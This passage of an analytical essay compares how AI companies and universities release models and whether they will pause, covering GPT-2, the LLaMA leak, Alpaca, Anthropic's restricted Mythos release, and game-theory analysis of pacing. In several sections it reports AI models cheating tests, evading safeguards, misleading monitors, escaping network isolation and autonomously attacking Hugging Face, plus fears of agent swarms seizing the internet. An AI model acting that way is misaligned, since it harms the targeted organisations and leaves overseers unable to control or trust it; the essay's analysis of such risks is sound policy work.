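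Still, a company can gain from a secret that it keeps for good reasons. Announcing that a model has found weaknesses too dangerous to describe is impressive, and outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. Withholding exact dates is also harder to justify than withholding the methods. Dates might reveal how quickly the models are improving, which could help an adversary, but they would also reveal how promptly the companies told the government.

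Secrecy may not work for long. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that other laboratories are advancing too, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the companies only need to keep the secret until most of the internet has changed its encryption. They expect to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027.

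This lets outsiders check the explanation later. As other organisations follow, publication should become less dangerous, although criminals and governments may have stored old messages they still want to read. If the companies then release their methods, or let an outside body decide whether to, their conduct will match the reason they gave. If they keep the methods secret long after the old encryption is out of use, the more likely explanation will be that they wanted an advantage.

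## Who is more careful about releasing models?

The models that found the weaknesses in encryption have not been released. A researcher with a finding can do little except publish it, delay publication or keep quiet. A developer with a new model can also let a few people use it, or let everyone use it without giving anyone a copy, and can later reverse some of these decisions.

### From internal use to open weights

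Irene Solaiman worked on OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table adapts these levels to show what a developer can take back.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Almost everything, unless somebody steals the model or it escapes |
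| Restricted release | Selected outsiders | Their access, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Staged release | More people, or stronger versions, at each step | The steps not yet taken |
| General access through an app or API | Any customer | Everyone's access |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing, because the copies remain |
| Fully open | Anyone, with the training data and code as well | Nothing |

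*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that developers offer a model through an API before releasing its weights, and look for dangerous features while they can still withdraw it.

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable became available to the public again on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. No developer could have obeyed such an order after releasing a model's weights. But withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it, such as collecting its answers to train another one.

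Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters of open weights see this permanence as an advantage, because no single company can control who uses the model. Permanence also helps academics repeat experiments, which they cannot do on a hosted model after the developer has replaced it.

### GPT-2 and its academic critics

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as the risk of malicious use, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

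OpenAI made these decisions itself but asked outsiders to study the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists four academic partners. Cornell studied how easily the model's text deceived people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's text. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums, where they found people discussing misuse but saw little technical skill and no sign of working tools. They suspected that publicity around GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, and acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals were harder to observe.

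*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction to the decision as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of risks without rigorously assessing them, and wanted academics to have the full model.

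Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, gave a fuller argument for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. In Zhang's view, society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Zhang argued that Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone learned that photographs can be faked. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2, or at least to commit to a release date.

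The critics were right about this model, since OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse. But Zhang's distinction supports restricting later models, because a program that breaks into computers can do damage even if its victims know such programs exist.

The delay also had a drawback. Vanya Cohen, who rebuilt GPT-2 at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed people copying it. OpenAI's partners could do such research during the delay, but OpenAI had chosen them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that nobody would fear losing it after reporting something unflattering. Companies that restrict access today still mostly choose the users themselves.

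### LLaMA's leak and Alpaca's short life

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to researchers case by case under a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody leaked the weights to the online forum 4chan, according to VentureBeat. Every approved researcher had received a copy, and Meta could not recall any of them. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 1,000 people had copies and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

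Meta alone decided to release LLaMA. In June, two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask what review Meta had carried out. They wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks (the letter is reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023, from Hawley's office). According to the senators, Meta's paper measured bias but contained little about preventing abuse, and LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also accepted that open access can help researchers find and fix faults. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but restated Meta's commitment to open science.

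The examples of misuse in the letter were fairly mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. Many developers gained a capable model they could study and alter. Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, with open weights that July. The leak therefore caused less harm than the senators feared, but more because of luck and LLaMA's limited abilities than because of Meta's precautions.

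Stanford was one of the institutions that received LLaMA with Meta's permission. In March 2023 eight researchers there used its smallest version to make a chatbot called Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500, and trained LLaMA on them for three hours, for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89.

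The researchers decided for themselves what to release, and their announcement does not mention any outside review. They published the data and the training recipe, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. They also opened a public demonstration, with an OpenAI filter and a hidden watermark in the text, even though they wrote that Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures and was not ready for general use. They explained their reasoning much more fully than Meta had, and acknowledged that the recipe might help people build harmful models.

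About a week later they closed the demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) notes that the source code stayed public. Anyone with LLaMA could therefore still build a similar chatbot without the filters for under $600.

Part of the team's reasoning is weak. Taori and colleagues argued that releasing the data, code and weights would add very little risk once people had the recipe. That is probably true, but they also chose to publish the recipe, which showed how to copy some of a company's model cheaply by training on its answers. Anthropic now treats such copying as a danger, and when it detects an attempt on Fable 5, it sends the request to a weaker model.

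### Mythos and the return of restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, it was the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release because it feared harm to society. Jack Clark, who had handled the public side of GPT-2's release at OpenAI, had since co-founded Anthropic.

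Anthropic had far better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These are Anthropic's figures, but The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also quotes outside programmers who had noticed a sudden improvement in AI-written security reports. It quotes the commentator Simon Willison as saying that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create excitement about it, but that he expected the caution was justified.

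Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour check of the model's alignment before staff could use it widely, the first such check the company had required. Government bodies and other outside groups tested the model later. Anthropic then gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

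Some people who were not on the approved list also gained access to the model. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the company kept the model online, partly from earlier leaks. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not used the model for attacks. The breach was embarrassing but less serious than the LLaMA leak, because the intruders used the model on servers that Anthropic controlled and did not have a copy.

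The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its approved partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a way around all the safeguards at once and had not found one, though the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress.

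The government's order came three days after that release, when officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past one safeguard. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws, so the order may have been an overreaction. Still, it led Anthropic to improve the safeguard before Fable returned, although it also cut off every customer for more than two weeks.

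Other companies soon restricted their models too. The White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

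### Open-weight developers

Developers who intend to release a model's weights have to check the model beforehand. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high capability. The test was sensible because an attacker with the weights could retrain the model in the same way.

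DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. That September, it published more about the model's safety in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, after the journal's reviewers asked for more detail. Academic review thus made the company more open, but it came too late to affect the release.

Universities also release model weights. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus together with the national supercomputing centre. They published its weights, training data and code, so it is more open than nearly all company models. It was also much less capable than the best company models, so releasing everything carried less risk than it would have for a model like Mythos.

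Open models limit what a careful company can achieve by restricting its own. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, June 2026) cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, was one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report. Those tests involved routine security work, so they do not show that Kimi equals Mythos. But restricting a model gives defenders extra time to repair their software only until somebody releases a comparable one.

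### Who can stop a release

University ethics boards seldom review what a new model might do to the public, and AI conferences have tried to fill this gap. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering benefits and possible harms. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. The following year they replaced the requirement with a checklist. Ethics reviewers still examine papers that other reviewers flag, and the organisers can reject a paper in serious cases.

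In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) studied the 2020 statements and concluded that authors needed better incentives to take them seriously, clearer guidance on what to write, and more open discussion of them. Even a strict conference could do little about releases, because it reviews only finished work and cannot stop authors from posting a model online.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers applying for certain grants to describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. They must discuss their answers with a panel from several disciplines and complete the process before they can receive the money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, evaluated its first year, which covered an AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded wanted to continue using it, and 58% thought it had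 influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%.

This review is binding only as a condition of funding, so it does not apply to a project that needs no grant from a participating programme. It also happens long before the researchers know what their model can do. The Alpaca team thanked Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which ran the grant programme in the evaluation, but Alpaca cost less than $600, and a project that cheap hardly needs a grant.

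A company can stop the release of any of its models, and has written rules about when to do so. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. They have much more power over a model than a Stanford panel does, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue.

A company's safety policy does not always determine how it releases a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though, according to the model's system card, its policy did not require it to. This caution is to Anthropic's credit, but another company with the same policy could have released the model to everyone. Companies can also be late in doing what their policies require. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critic's post, accuses the company of publishing its account of the model's risks later than it had promised.

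Google had a clearer lapse in March 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without the safety report it had publicly committed to providing with major models. It published a short report about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental, but that label did not reduce the risk to the people using it. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its pledge. Google may have tested the model thoroughly before the launch, but outsiders could not know without the report. No company rule or government agency made Google delay the release.

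### Models that never leave the company

Companies keep some models for internal use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and other work. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions it trains, so it was not necessarily withheld for safety reasons.

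In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal because they could not release them safely. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives two reasons for the worry. The first is that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat and get around its safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models had concealed their reasoning or given monitors misleading explanations, so tests might no longer show whether a model was safe.

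Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. A middle option, which the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2026) also describes, was to offer the strongest models only for particular purposes, such as business or scientific work. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements might slow its releases.

Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and pointed to a recent delay in training. OpenAI's experience supports Anthropic's main point. In September, according to unwire.hk, an internal OpenAI research model broke through the barriers meant to isolate it from other networks. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) recounts that an unreleased OpenAI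 model also took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to any test.

Restricting a model to internal use prevents some harm, since criminals would have to steal the model to misuse it. But it does little about a model that misbehaves by itself, and staff may give the model access to the company's code and computers. It also prevents outsiders from looking for faults, while only the company benefits from what the model can do. A company could keep a model internal for that advantage and describe the decision as caution. Greg Casar, the congressman who wants to ban uncontrollable AI, said the public should hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

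### The institution or the model

Comparing institutions that had similar models helps separate the effect of the institution from the power of its models. This was possible in 2019, when several groups had models close to GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues report that a student at the Technical University of Munich rebuilt GPT-2, planned to publish it, and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published its version, partly to show that people could copy GPT-2. Hugging Face held back some of its models, while Salesforce released its own. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute released their model, Grover, in stages. Universities and companies both had cautious and less cautious people, so the kind of institution explains little of the difference in caution.

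How carefully a model is released depends more on its power than on who developed it. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to anyone, but a few months later, under much the same managers, it restricted access to Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities were far greater. OpenAI likewise limited Astra's most dangerous abilities while making the rest of the model widely available.

A model's power explains only part of how it is released, because companies with comparable models make different choices. Their business models probably explain some of the difference. A company that sells access to its models loses money if it gives away the weights, while one that is trying to catch up can win users that way. Hawley and Blumenthal noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Anthropic's caution about releasing weights and Meta's willingness to release them were both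 in their commercial interest.

No university has had a model like Mythos to release. The academic releases discussed here involved much weaker models, for which openness was easier to justify. It would be unfair to call universities careless because Stanford published a recipe for a small chatbot, or careful because they have never released a model capable of hacking a bank.

Universities and companies clearly differ in the precautions they can take. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. It can also monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Alpaca's filter was borrowed from OpenAI, and even a demonstration of the model was expensive to host. Sharing weights and code costs much less than running a monitored service. A university group that wants others to use its model is therefore likely to share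 the weights and code, which it cannot undo, however careful its members are.

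## Who is willing to pause?

A company that restricts access to a finished model can still use it internally. Stopping before the model is trained would also avoid the dangers of internal use, but the developer would give up the revenue and discoveries the model would have produced. Professors and company executives have both said that AI developers should accept some of this loss.

A moratorium is an agreed stop on a defined class of work until a stated condition is met, and is meant to cover everyone who might do that work. A delay by one company covers only that company, which can end it at any time. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. Amodei describes it as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm this. People often call all three a "pause", which makes it easy to overstate what someone has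 agreed to. Amodei has delayed his own company's next model and campaigns for pacing, but he opposes a moratorium.

### A race between two laboratories

The usual explanation for why laboratories keep going is that each is afraid of stopping alone. To illustrate this with a simple game, suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better for the laboratory that gets it.

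| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

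Now suppose somebody imposes a penalty of 2 on any laboratory that races. Pausing is then the better choice whatever a laboratory's rival does. If the rival pauses, the laboratory gets 3 from pausing and 2 from racing. If the rival races, it gets 0 from pausing and −1 from racing.

With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would deter racing if a laboratory that raced were certain to be penalized. If inspectors catch only 40% of violations, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per violation, and both laboratories go back to racing. The penalty would then have to exceed 2.5, so an agreement to pause depends as much on inspection as on punishment.

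Laboratories can sometimes restrain each other without an enforcer if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that each will pause until the other races once, and will then race in every later round. Let d be the chance that there is another round. A laboratory that keeps pausing expects 3 per round, or 3/(1 − d) in total. One that breaks the agreement expects 4 in that round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d) in total. Pausing is better when d is above one third. That condition is not demanding, but the argument depends on each laboratory being able to see what the other did, and on one round of racing not deciding the contest. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, a short lead might become permanent, and there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

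The numbers also leave out the possibility that racing ends in disaster for everybody. If each laboratory got −1 when both raced, a laboratory facing a rival determined to race would do better to pause and get 0. But this holds only if its pause makes the disaster less likely. If the rival could cause the disaster by itself, pausing alone might be worth −2, and racing would again be the better choice. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his critics is about which case is closer to the truth.

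A company that pauses mainly risks losing revenue, investment and market position, while a university group risks losing scientific credit. A group that pauses alone may miss the chance to publish the first paper on a subject, and so lose a grant, a prize or a student's chance of a job. Biologists faced that kind of loss when they halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Funders and journals can penalize university groups that don't pause by refusing them money or publication, but they have little power over companies.

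### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The first widely noticed call for AI laboratories to stop came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organised an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

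The best-known AI researchers who signed worked at universities, including Yoshua Bengio at Montreal and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Signatories from companies included Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and a few researchers at DeepMind, among them Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded the institute. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the organisers did little checking at first and had to remove some forgeries, so the total is poor evidence of opinion in either sector.

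No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman said the next month that it missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The professors had less to lose than the executives, since none of them was training a rival to GPT-4. That may have made it easier for them to speak, though it does not make their judgement any worse. Geoffrey Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

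Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because the laboratories would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The objection has some force, since much of what companies now know about misbehaving agents comes from models that did not exist then. But the signatories also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up regulators, work that legislators could have started without better models.

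In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The ban is closer to a true moratorium than the 2023 proposal because it would end when those conditions were met, not after a number of months.

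Hinton signed this time, along with Bengio, Russell and people outside the field as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies again did not sign, and their companies kept building more capable models. The bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders to ban uncontrollable AI has a similar aim.

### What company employees asked for

In July 2026 the call came from employees of frontier AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 of their signatures soon after it appeared, and 1,224 a day later. The signatories worked at nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Amodei signed, and so did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging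 Face.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Their explanation closely matches the game. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once.

The open letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz admired this as careful drafting, because people could sign whether they wanted to slow down immediately or only to have the option. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone would accept a pause now. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his name. He wanted laboratories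 to voluntarily start designing the mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and OpenAI roughly 4,500, so even if all 1,224 people who signed the letter had worked at those two companies, they would have been about an eighth of the staff. Many employees do no research, though, and others may have agreed with the letter but not heard of it in its first two days.

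Signing was also fairly safe at some companies. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Anthropic had already argued in June for a way to slow or pause dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary), so an employee there who signed was agreeing with the chief executive.

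### What researchers say when asked

Open letters record only the people who agree with them, so they cannot show how many university or company researchers would slow down. A survey could, but few seem to have compared the two groups on this question.

The largest relevant survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 35% of respondents said a slower rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current rate and 38% a faster one. The figures combine academics and company researchers, and predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

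The respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the fear of stopping alone, which is the main reason the laboratories race in the game. The survey therefore shows that a large minority of researchers wanted everybody to go slower, but not how many would have slowed down first. A professor and a company scientist could easily agree that everybody should slow down and disagree about whether to go first.

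### Amodei's first essay and its backers

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

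Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that governments finally try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) contrasts Amodei's essay with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Amodei repeated most of Coxon's diagnosis, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking regardless of its competitors was admitting the evaluators. That step does not slow development, and the steps that would slow it depended on other companies or governments.

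One obstacle was competition law, which generally prevents rival firms from agreeing to limit what they produce and might also cover an agreement to develop AI more slowly. According to Infobae, Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that the companies could talk. It may therefore be illegal for two companies to arrange the outcome worth 3 to each laboratory by themselves. University scientists who agree to hold off on an experiment have much less reason to worry, because they have no product to restrict.

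Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported the essay. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." The people who could have enforced a slowdown were less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

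This is roughly what the game predicts. Executives who expect to race anyway have good reason to want a rule that binds all of them. But they risk little by asking for one when the president has ruled it out, so their support doesn't show how they would behave if he changed his mind.

A week after the essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. This broke no commitment, because Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, but it shows that "pacing" rules out little until someone defines it with a number.

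### Pauses after an accident

OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for its latest models on 18 August, a few weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI says that in September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost".

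Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four of the company's models got into outside computer systems during tests. The company then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier environments in which it trains models by rewarding success.

So OpenAI and Anthropic will both voluntarily stop some work after something has gone wrong. These pauses are more convincing than signatures because the companies gave up research time. But a company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers also has to consider lawsuits and regulators, and continuing might have been worse for it than stopping. A pause when nothing has gone wrong would therefore be better evidence that a company is willing to stop.

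### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident or concern had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

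The delay probably costs Anthropic money. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost the company nearly $800 million in revenue. The 10% is a guess, and Anthropic may make up some of the time later in development. It could also lose more if customers move to a rival and stay there.

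Anthropic can afford this. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion in the middle of the year, and it raised a further $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. It also didn't delay the products it was already selling. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, although it has held back general release of some newer models until its filters for misuse improve. Judging by Amodei's account, the company has made a larger sacrifice before. He has said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months.

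Anthropic is also freer to pause than most listed companies. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders, so the founders could have chosen a longer one.

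### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when security and alignment are good enough. In the game, a rival that cannot tell whether its competitor has paused has no reason to pause in return, so an unverified delay does little to bring about an agreement.

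Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, gives some support. In the section on risks, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The blogger infers that this is the delay Amodei announced five weeks later. That seems likely, though Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. Because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, even the blogger, who distrusts Anthropic, believes that it moved some date.

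The prospectus presented the delay to investors as a business risk, alongside a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", while the essay presented it to the public as an example for other companies to follow. Both descriptions can be true, and the first makes the second more believable, because a company selling shares would rather not report a disadvantage it does not have. But if Anthropic had already decided on the delay by October for fear of theft, it was partly protecting its own property, which any company might do.

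Evaluators working inside a company, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic from August to October, could settle such questions by comparing the training schedule before and after a delay and publishing the dates. Nobody seems to have done so in this case. Anthropic also has not said that anyone will check whether it keeps to its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, and the company itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as safety work.

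Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei had written. The rise is therefore not good evidence that caution benefits a company, or that a laboratory that pauses alone would get something better than 0 in the game. It does suggest that investors did not expect six weeks to do the company serious harm.

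### Six weeks or three days

Delaying one stage of training delays AI progress by less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but a slightly higher figure would still be only about a twentieth of the six weeks.

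The same forecasters expect more from making companies wait before they use a new model to help develop the next one.

| Measure | Projected median effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
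| A 60–90 day wait of the same kind | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The estimated effects of the waits are based on the assumption that the waits continue throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, while the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland also stresses that the projections for the 60–90 day wait are highly uncertain. The forecasters want a much longer pause, so they have some reason to emphasise how little a short one achieves. But they give the 14-day wait considerable credit, so they are unlikely to be simply dismissing whatever Anthropic does.

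Amodei justified the six weeks by the security and alignment work they would allow, not by how far they would postpone dangerous capabilities. A delay of three days could help a lot if the resulting model is much harder to steal. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge the delay by that standard yet, because the company has not published a list of what it intends to fix by January.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because competing American companies are so close to one another. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it may now make as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 then. The delay can therefore significantly weaken Anthropic's competitive position while barely slowing AI development worldwide, since the other companies did not stop.

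### How long safety would take

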